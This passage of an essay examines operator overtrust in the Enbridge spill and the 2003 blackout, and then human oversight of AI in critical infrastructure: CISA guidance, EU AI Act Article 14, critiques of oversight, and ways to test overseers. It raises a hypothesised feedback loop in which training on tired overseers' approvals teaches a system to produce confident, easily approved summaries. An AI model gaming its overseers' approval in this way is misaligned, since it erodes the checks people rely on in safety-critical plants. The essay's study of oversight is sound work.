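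These operators were attentive. *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, the Task Force's earlier report, mentions one who by 13:13 was worried about low voltages, which he could see, and asked power plants for support. Once the alarms had stopped, though, the operators could have responded only if they noticed that the alarms were missing or believed a stranger on the telephone over their own equipment.

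FirstEnergy told the press that it had missed the line failures because its alarm system was not working. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the report of NERC, the industry's reliability council, instead attributes the blackout to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, rather than to "inanimate events" such as a failed alarm processor. The *Los Angeles Times*' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports the Task Force's view that FirstEnergy could have prevented the disaster by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area. FirstEnergy could have done so only if its operators had understood the danger, and they had about 20 minutes left when they learned that their alarms had failed. Of the four accidents, this one involved the largest share of fault for the organisation and the smallest for the operators.

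### Line 6B: correct alarms that staff explained away

The Enbridge pipeline spill in Michigan looks at first like the opposite error, since the leak detector worked and people did not trust it. At 17:58 on 25 July 2010, near the end of a planned shutdown, a crack nearly seven feet long opened in the pipeline, Line 6B, near Marshall. According to the NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), three shifts in the control room in Edmonton, Canada, took more than 17 hours to discover the rupture.

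| Time | Evidence of a leak | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 17:58–18:05 | Pressure at Marshall collapses, and the software raises its most serious leak alarm | An analyst attributes the alarm to a vapour bubble |
| 21:25 | A resident reports a very strong smell of gas or crude oil to the emergency services | Firefighters search for natural gas, find none and do not call Enbridge |
| 4:04–5:03 | The line restarts, with repeated leak alarms and almost no pressure beyond Marshall | Staff think the line has drained and keep pumping to fill it |
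| 7:20–7:52 | A second restart brings more leak alarms, and the pressure stays below about 4 pounds per square inch | The analyst has called the alarms "false" |
| 10:16 | A shift leader asks whether to send somebody to walk the line | A regional manager thinks not, since nobody has telephoned about a leak |
| 11:17 | A gas company worker reports oil in a creek | Staff close the valves within about a minute |

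The pipe released about 843,000 gallons of oil, 81% of which the staff pumped in during the two restarts. A supervisor had approved a third restart just before the call. By 2012 the clean-up had cost more than $767 million.

Enbridge's staff blamed the leak alarms on "column separation", in which a bubble of vapour forms where a line is not full. It is common on hilly routes and during starts and stops, and it makes the leak software unreliable. The staff knew this, so some distrust of the alarms was warranted. But a ruptured pipe also empties, and the software then shows column separation too. Discounting leak alarms whenever the software shows column separation therefore means discounting them after a large rupture, when they matter most. The staff needed other evidence to distinguish a rupture from ordinary column separation.

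The people in the control room had evidence of a leak. The land around Marshall is fairly flat, which makes a bubble there unlikely. During the first restart, the operator was pumping about 396,000 gallons an hour into the line, but after nearly an hour the terminal at the far end had received 71,062 gallons. Pressure that doesn't rise with more pumping is also a bad sign. At about five in the morning, the operator told a colleague at the terminal that either the line had drained "or else I'm leaking", and he later said that something about it felt wrong. The colleague told investigators that he had raised the possibility of a leak with both shift leaders and the analyst, who dismissed it.

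One analyst said that three of every five calls he received during a shift were due to column separation, a vapour bubble in the pipeline, and few of the staff had ever seen a rupture. A bubble was the obvious guess for Enbridge's pipelines as a whole, but a poor one for Line 6B, where the control centre had recorded only three such alarms in the previous year, all of them a long way from Marshall. The staff's general expectation was reasonable, but they did not look up the records that would have shown it did not apply to this line.

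The control room put too much trust in the analyst's judgment and in the absence of calls and alarms, though not in the leak detector itself. The analyst's job was to say whether the software was working, but he also supplied a cause and recommended another start with more pumping power, and people senior to him deferred. The regional manager thought that in such fine weather somebody would have noticed a rupture and called. Residents had been calling the local emergency number since the previous evening, but nobody at Enbridge asked. The first shift stopped worrying when the leak alarm cleared a few minutes after the rupture, although such alarms clear when the oil stops moving.

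The NTSB attributed the failure to "pervasive organizational failures", and the details of the control room support this. Enbridge trained its operators individually, never as teams. The training simulator had no leak-software alarms, so operators practised recognising leaks from pressures alone. Shift leaders did not have to prove that they still understood pipelines. Different departments wrote the procedures for operators and analysts and used different terms, so the analyst thought the operator was deciding whether there was a leak, while the operator thought the analyst had already decided.

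### Whether anyone saw intentions in the machine

Neither NTSB report describes a crew member or operator who thought that the equipment wanted something, meant well or had a will of its own. The President's Commission and the Task Force list causes such as poor training, misleading instruments, missing procedures and untrimmed trees, not beliefs of this kind. Similarly, when Enbridge's regional manager doubted that there was a leak and suspected "the computer" or "the instrumentation", he meant that a device was faulty.

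Some operators may have thought of the machines as agents even though the reports don't mention it. Investigators asked about alarms, procedures, training and sleep, and had no reason to ask an officer whether he felt that the autopilot knew the way. But they could explain each error without such thoughts, so severe errors of trust do not require anthropomorphism. One operator accepted the apparent meaning of a light. Officers relied on a receiver that had worked for years. Operators in one control room heard no alarms and assumed that nothing was wrong, and those in another attributed the alarms they heard to a familiar technical cause.

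Research on agency attribution gives some reason to expect this. The autopilots that seemed to pilots to have a will of their own had visibly done something unexpected. The *Royal Majesty*'s receiver also changed mode without a command, but the map went on showing the ship on its track, so the officers saw nothing that needed explaining. Alarm software that stops silently also leaves operators with nothing to explain. The most dangerous failures may be the least likely to make a machine seem alive, because they look like normal operation. Enbridge's alarms did need explaining, but people who already have a technical explanation have little reason to attribute moods and motives to a machine.

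None of these machines had a voice, a name or a friendly manner, so the accidents cannot show how such features would have affected trust. A rule against humanlike design would have prevented none of them, including the Enbridge accident, where a human analyst was the most persuasive voice in the control room.

### Judging trust after the outcome is known

A sceptic could say that "overtrust" only means trust that turned out badly. If Line 6B had been short of oil, the second restart might have filled it, and nobody would have written a report. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had relied on GPS for years and had reached port. On this view, investigators who know the outcome pick out the clues that pointed to it, then blame people for missing them among all the others. Moray and Inagaki made a similar complaint about the word "complacency".

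Public comment on the 2010 Enbridge spill was harsher on the staff than the official investigation was. Michigan Public's *Enbridge employees compared to 'Keystone Cops' in 2010 Kalamazoo River oil spill* (2012) reports that the NTSB's chair likened the staff to the bungling policemen of silent films, and that three shifts "ignored" numerous alarms. According to the NTSB's own report, staff discussed the alarms with analysts, shift leaders and a supervisor, but reached the wrong conclusion. The report calls it "natural" for them to have assumed column separation, given how rare ruptures were and how often starts and stops set off the alarms.

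One can judge trust without using the outcome by asking whether it went beyond the evidence available at the time. By that standard, if officers never deliberately compared their GPS with the other receiver, their trust in the GPS was unwarranted on every voyage, including those that ended safely in Boston.

Rules written before an accident also help, because they can't have been shaped by knowledge of the outcome. Enbridge required its staff to shut a line down if they could not resolve a suspected column separation within ten minutes. It adopted the limit after a spill in 1991, when staff in the same control centre blamed column separation and faulty instruments while pumping oil into a ruptured line for more than an hour. Enbridge also required staff to treat the line as leaking if more than 10% of the oil failed to arrive. The first restart lasted 59 minutes and the second 32, both well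 over ten minutes.

The stakes were also clear in advance. Suppose the staff had put the chance of a leak at only one in 100. The two restarts sent about 683,000 gallons into the line, so the expected spill was still about 6,800 gallons. They could have weighed that against the effort of telephoning the emergency services in Marshall, who had been receiving reports of a smell since 21:25.

By this standard, the people involved deserve very different degrees of blame. FirstEnergy's operators had almost no evidence of a problem before the call at 14:32, so it would be unfair to say that they trusted their alarms too much at 14:20. The criticism becomes fairer with each later call. At Three Mile Island, this criticism applies more to the people who chose and accepted the light than to those who read it at four in the morning. On the *Royal Majesty*, the chief officer's mistake about the buoy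 was careless but understandable, since a target had appeared when and where he expected one. Less than two hours before the grounding, a fishing boat radioed a cruise ship at what was in fact the *Royal Majesty*'s position. The NTSB thought it reasonable that the officer on watch did not answer, because the position was so far from where he believed he was and the call did not sound urgent.

Accident reports still can't establish how common such trust is or how often it does harm, because investigators seldom study the voyages and restarts that go well. Those uneventful cases can also make a risky practice seem safe. One Enbridge operator said that the staff had become used to exceeding the ten-minute limit. On the night of the spill, a shift leader relied on an unapproved draft procedure that allowed more time. A colleague had used it successfully earlier that year, on a line that really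 had been drained. The staff were judging the practice by its results, as the sceptic says investigators do, and those results had been good until July 2010.

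## Human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure

In the four accidents between 1979 and 2010, staff supervised instruments and software whose rules an engineer could look up. Utilities and transport companies now also use AI systems that learn from data, and governments want people to oversee these too. The new government rules list the abilities an overseer should have, but contain much less about how a company would check for them.

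### Advice and action

Much of the AI in infrastructure only gives advice. According to HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, utilities use it to detect unusual behaviour on the power grid, and transport systems use it to predict disruptions. Other systems take action themselves, such as those that manage load in real time. OpenMined's *Moving fast doesn't have to break things* lists this among current uses, along with dashboards that analyse control-system data and decision-support tools made up of several AI agents.

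A system's place in the control hierarchy roughly indicates whether it advises or acts. The examples in the table come from guidance on AI in operational technology published in December 2025. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, published it with the FBI, the US National Security Agency and agencies in Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand.

| Level | Example | Advises or acts |
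|---|---|---|
| Controllers beside the equipment | A small pre-trained model balances load or helps keep the process in a safe state | Can act |
| Supervision of one process | A model notices early signs of a fault and alerts operators | Advises |
| Supervision of a whole site | A model predicts when equipment will need maintenance | Advises |
| Business networks | Language models and agents improve workflows and analyse exported data | Mostly advises, though cyber defences may act |

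Language models mostly belong in the last row. Pacific Gas and Electric, for example, announced in 2024 that staff at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California would use a generative AI tool to search technical documents, a task separate from controlling the reactor.

Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four arrangements for human oversight. People may have no routine part, as when software balances a grid within milliseconds. A person *on the loop* monitors and can override a system that acts by itself, which suits steady operation. A person *in the loop* must approve an action before the system can proceed, which suits decisions such as how to restore service after a failure. A person *in command* sets the AI's goals and limits, as in a crisis. One plant may need several of these arrangements at once.

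Each kind of supervision has a drawback, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Approving every decision gives the strongest control, but it is slow and turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions. Watching for exceptions is faster but depends on vigilance, which fades. Setting objectives and reviewing overall results works for large numbers of decisions but reveals individual harms late.

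An advisory system can also end up in control without any change to its software. If an operator approves all 200 recommendations she receives in a shift without checking them, the AI is in effect running the process, even though her approval is still formally required.

### The 2025 guidance

CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that operators who rely too much on AI may overlook critical safety information that the AI misses, and may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Staff may also misread its output or lack the expertise to deal with a malfunction.

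False alarms cause needless shutdowns, add to operators' mental load and distract them, which can lead to further mistakes. The agencies tell companies to compare the number of false positives with the base rate of true ones, but their own worked example omits this comparison. In the example, a company that wants an AI system to predict generator failures 30 days ahead sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but requires only that erroneous alarms be "rare".

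The agencies' firmest judgement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can produce plausible but false information. Models have improved greatly in the year since, but a company would still have to show that a particular model is reliable enough. If a safety function may fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, the company would need about 30,000 representative trials without a failure, by the rule of three, and may have to repeat the trials for a new version of the model.

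It is less clear what counts as making a decision. Suppose a language model summarises 100 alarms for an operator and leaves out the one about falling pressure. She still decides what to do, but the summary determines which alarms she knows about. The agencies mention the danger of giving false information to decision-makers, so a cautious company would apply the agencies' judgement to such summaries too.

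They recommend that companies test AI on separate equipment before using it on a live process, and set limits at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Data should flow out of the control system to the AI, so that the AI has no standing access to the controls. Logs should record the AI under its own identity so that investigators can distinguish its actions from a person's. Companies should also require suppliers to let them switch off AI features and to notify them if a product is found to give improper advice.

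Another recommendation is to train staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. This may be the most valuable check because it can reveal a failure that produces no alarm. It works only if the evidence is independent, unlike the positions the *Royal Majesty*'s officers plotted on their chart. An operator hundreds of miles from the pipe cannot hear or smell it, so a company with remote control rooms would have to keep people in the field or install separate sensors.

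The guidance is weaker on how oversight affects the people doing it. The agencies list increased trust as a benefit of keeping people in the loop, but more trust is a benefit only if the system deserves it. They also write that oversight "maintains human training, which is critical in an emergency". Bainbridge argued nearly the opposite, that people lose their skills when they only watch. Both can be right, depending on the job. An operator gets some practice if she works out her own answer before approving a recommendation, but very little if she just clicks "approve".

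The guidance is voluntary, and it leaves each company to decide how much human checking is enough.

### Whether anyone will be able to take over

A company can retrain operators who have lost their skills only if it hired operators in the first place. In *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Price (2026) warns that training and career routes could collapse if employers or governments assume that permanent automation is close. There might then be too few people to do essential work.

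In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment report published on 3 December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to gradually displace workers, leaving fewer opportunities for people to intervene in real time or reverse course. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, exposing themselves to cyber threats they still struggle with. They think the stakes are higher now because a failed AI model at a bank might produce an unnecessary fraud alert, while a failed control system at a utility could cut off power or water.

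They argue that safeguards need to come soon, before changing course becomes too expensive. The internet comparison supports this, since it is cheaper to plan a manual fallback before a company has dismissed the people who could run it. They also point out that AI in turn depends on infrastructure, because it needs electricity, water and telecommunications. An operator managing a blackout could therefore lose an AI tool that runs in a distant data centre. A fallback plan would be of little use to her if it assumed that the rest of the network was working.

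### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

In the European Union, human oversight of some infrastructure AI will be a legal duty. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a guide to the law, lists AI safety components in critical infrastructure among high-risk uses. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that this covers digital infrastructure, road traffic and utilities such as water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's list does not name oil pipelines, so a leak detector that uses machine learning could be high-risk under this heading on a gas supply line but not on an oil line. A program that only balances volumes by rules that engineers wrote probably does not count as AI under the Act.

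Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much. The Act does not forbid full automation, but companies that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

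Making operators aware of automation bias is a modest aim, because a company can do it without letting them see a system fail during training, which is the best-supported remedy for complacency. Article 14 of the EU AI Act also concerns what a system's design enables people to do, and does not set a share of errors that they must catch.

These duties were due to apply to infrastructure from August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744, postponed them to December 2027. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The official text says that technical standards and national arrangements for assessing systems were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. This is a reasonable ground for delay, since Article 14 is too general for an engineer to know from it what to build. But the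 original Act exempted most high-risk systems already in use when the duties began, unless their design later changed significantly. If that exemption still applies, systems bought during the sixteen-month delay could stay outside the rules for decades, because plants can keep equipment that long.

The same regulation narrows the meaning of "safety component". A system has a safety function if the purpose set by its supplier is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, efficiency or convenience have none. This should spare harmless software from needless paperwork, but operators sometimes rely on a system for something its supplier did not intend. Suppose a supplier sells an AI tool to reduce the cost of pumping, and the tool also flags unusual pressures. Operators may come to treat the absence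 of a warning as evidence that the line is sound. They then depend on the tool for safety, although its supplier did not give it a safety function.

The regulation also softens a training requirement. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

### The argument that oversight gives false assurance

Some critics think that rules of this kind can make matters worse. Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). His argument, applied to infrastructure, runs as follows:

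1. Oversight protects people only if overseers can detect a system's errors and correct them in time.
2. The evidence shows that they often cannot.
3. A rule requiring an overseer therefore often adds a person without adding much protection.
4. Officials and companies nevertheless treat her presence as protection, so they accept systems they should have rejected and avoid responsibility for the harm.

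Suppose an AI system at a plant gives one wrong recommendation in 1,000, and the company assumes that the operator catches 95% of these errors. The company then expects one error in 20,000 recommendations to get through. If the operator catches only 40%, about one in 1,700 gets through, which is twelve times as many. The operator still prevents some harm. But if the company did not install an automatic pressure limit because it overestimated the operator, the plant is less safe than it would have been with an accurate estimate.

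Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people get worse at overseeing AI agents as they do it. An agent keeps asking its user to approve actions, and she stops paying close attention to what she approves. It also produces plans, reasoning and records faster than she can read them, so she takes shortcuts, as experienced programmers do when they assume that an agent will follow its plan. She also does less of the underlying work herself and gradually loses the knowledge she needs to spot mistakes.

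Mitchell and colleagues also describe the risk of a feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate AI systems. Tired overseers tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training on their approvals could teach the system to produce more such summaries, which would make the next overseer's job harder. The mechanism is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues do not demonstrate it in a working system.

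*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) argues, from the case of policing, that human review of general-purpose AI is incoherent for many tasks, because a person can verify the AI's analysis only by repeating it, so the AI saves no work. This is true of some tasks, such as summarising a thousand pages of maintenance records. But checking an answer is often quicker than finding it. If an AI system reports a leak between two pumping stations, an operator can compare the pressures at both in a minute, even if finding the leak herself would have taken an hour. She can also redo a random sample of the AI's work to estimate how often it is wrong.

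The second step of Green's argument has good support from experiments in which students, pilots and medical students followed wrong advice or overlooked problems that an aid had failed to flag. Mitchell and colleagues' claim that oversight does lasting damage is less certain. Their paper states a position and reports no experiment, and its evidence on agents comes largely from programmers and from studies of people who write or reason with chatbots. Control-room staff have more training and usually more rules, although they can spend years without seeing a real emergency.

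The fourth step is the hardest to prove, because proof requires showing what a company would have done without the overseer. In the Enbridge spill, the operator and the analyst each relied on the other to judge whether there was a leak, which shows how this step could happen. A rule can also leave an operator blamed for a design she could not have corrected. The FAA's principle "avoid personification" comes from a related worry that describing AI as a person obscures the designer's responsibility.

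The argument is a convincing reason not to treat an overseer's presence as proof of safety, but it doesn't show that a plant would be safer without her. An operator who catches 40% of errors is worth having, as long as nobody relies on her to catch 95%.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

A recent military case shows what human checks can miss and what they can catch. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the case for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An intelligence report that circulated in the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran, claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked an AI chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started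 a war'* (2026), which summarises the CNN story.

The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship but called off the operation after officials found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Military aircraft were already in the air when the error came to light. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said that the intelligence report was "entirely false" but "almost started a war".

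Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, thinks this looks like a textbook example of automation bias. He may be right, but he acknowledges that nobody has reported exactly how the analyst used the chatbot or how officials discovered the mistake. If the manifest plainly listed something harmless and the analyst didn't read it, that would be the weaker kind of automation bias. If the entries were ambiguous and the analyst had no other evidence, there may have been nothing to contradict the chatbot, and the failure would be passing on a guess as a finding.

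Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, recalls that poor analysts failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the information came from. This matters most for the people who were acting on an intelligence report and may not have known that a chatbot was behind it, so they had little reason to adjust their trust. An operator in a control room has the same problem when a colleague passes on an AI system's conclusion as his own.

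The case partly supports both sides. The first person in the loop did not stop the error, but somebody later did, before anyone boarded the ship. An accident investigator would want to know whether that second check was routine or lucky, because only a routine check would be reliable next time.

### What a test of oversight would measure

Defenders of oversight can reply that these failures call for better design and evidence that it works. Green himself wants agencies to justify any proposed human oversight with evidence before they adopt an algorithm, and then to submit it to public review. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls oversight "fictional" when it keeps the appearance of control without the substance. The paper recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection from their organisation to judge independently.

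Mitchell and colleagues propose many changes to the job itself. A company can limit what an agent may do without approval, so that the agent asks only when a decision needs judgement. It can have the agent finish a unit of work and present the changes together, and let software check whatever doesn't need a person. It can also rotate staff, enforce breaks and make sure that the person who approves the output doesn't gain from approving it. They doubt that any one of these measures is enough.

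Existing standards cover part of the testing. Sharma and Pursiainen describe a 2024 ISO specification on whether people can observe an AI system, take control of it and verify that control passes to them. An engineer can test in an afternoon whether the stop button works, but it is harder to establish whether an operator will realise that she needs to press it. That would require at least the measurements in the table.

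| What to measure | How | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the AI's errors that operators catch | Plant known errors among its recommendations | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Share of its correct output that they reject | Count rejections of recommendations known to be right | Some rejections may be sensible caution |
| Time taken to correct an error | Compare it with the time before damage occurs, in a simulator | People expect trouble in a simulator |
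| Time spent on each review | See whether it rises for harder cases and falls over a shift | Shorter reviews may reflect growing skill |
| Performance without the AI | Switch it off during exercises | Exercises may repeat familiar faults |

The first two measurements have to be interpreted together, like Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios, because an operator who catches 60% of planted errors but also rejects 60% of correct recommendations cannot tell good advice from bad.

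It takes time to measure reliably how well an operator catches errors. If she catches all 30 planted errors, the company can be 95% confident only that she misses fewer than about one in ten errors of that kind. At one planted error a week, this test would take seven months. The company could get a result sooner by pooling data from several operators, but the average could be good even if one of them catches almost nothing on night shifts.

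Testing operators with planted errors also affects the results, because people watch more carefully when failures are common. A test with an error every week may overstate how well operators would catch an error that occurs naturally once in three years. If the company keeps planting errors, this is an advantage, because the test doubles as training. If it stops once everyone has passed, the results will gradually stop reflecting how well the operators perform. Engineers would also have to keep planted errors from reaching the equipment, which is easier on a simulator or with a system that only gives advice.

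Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to target it. An operator whose bonus depends on long review times can leave the review window open while doing something else. Catching planted errors is harder to fake, but if the company punishes missed errors and ignores needless rejections, she might become suspicious of every recommendation.

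The company also needs to decide before the test what it will do if its operators fail. More training may help if they didn't know what to look for. If the error causes damage in ten seconds and they need a minute to respond, more training won't make them fast enough. The company would then have to add an automatic limit that doesn't depend on the AI, restrict the AI to advice, or leave it out of that part of the plant.
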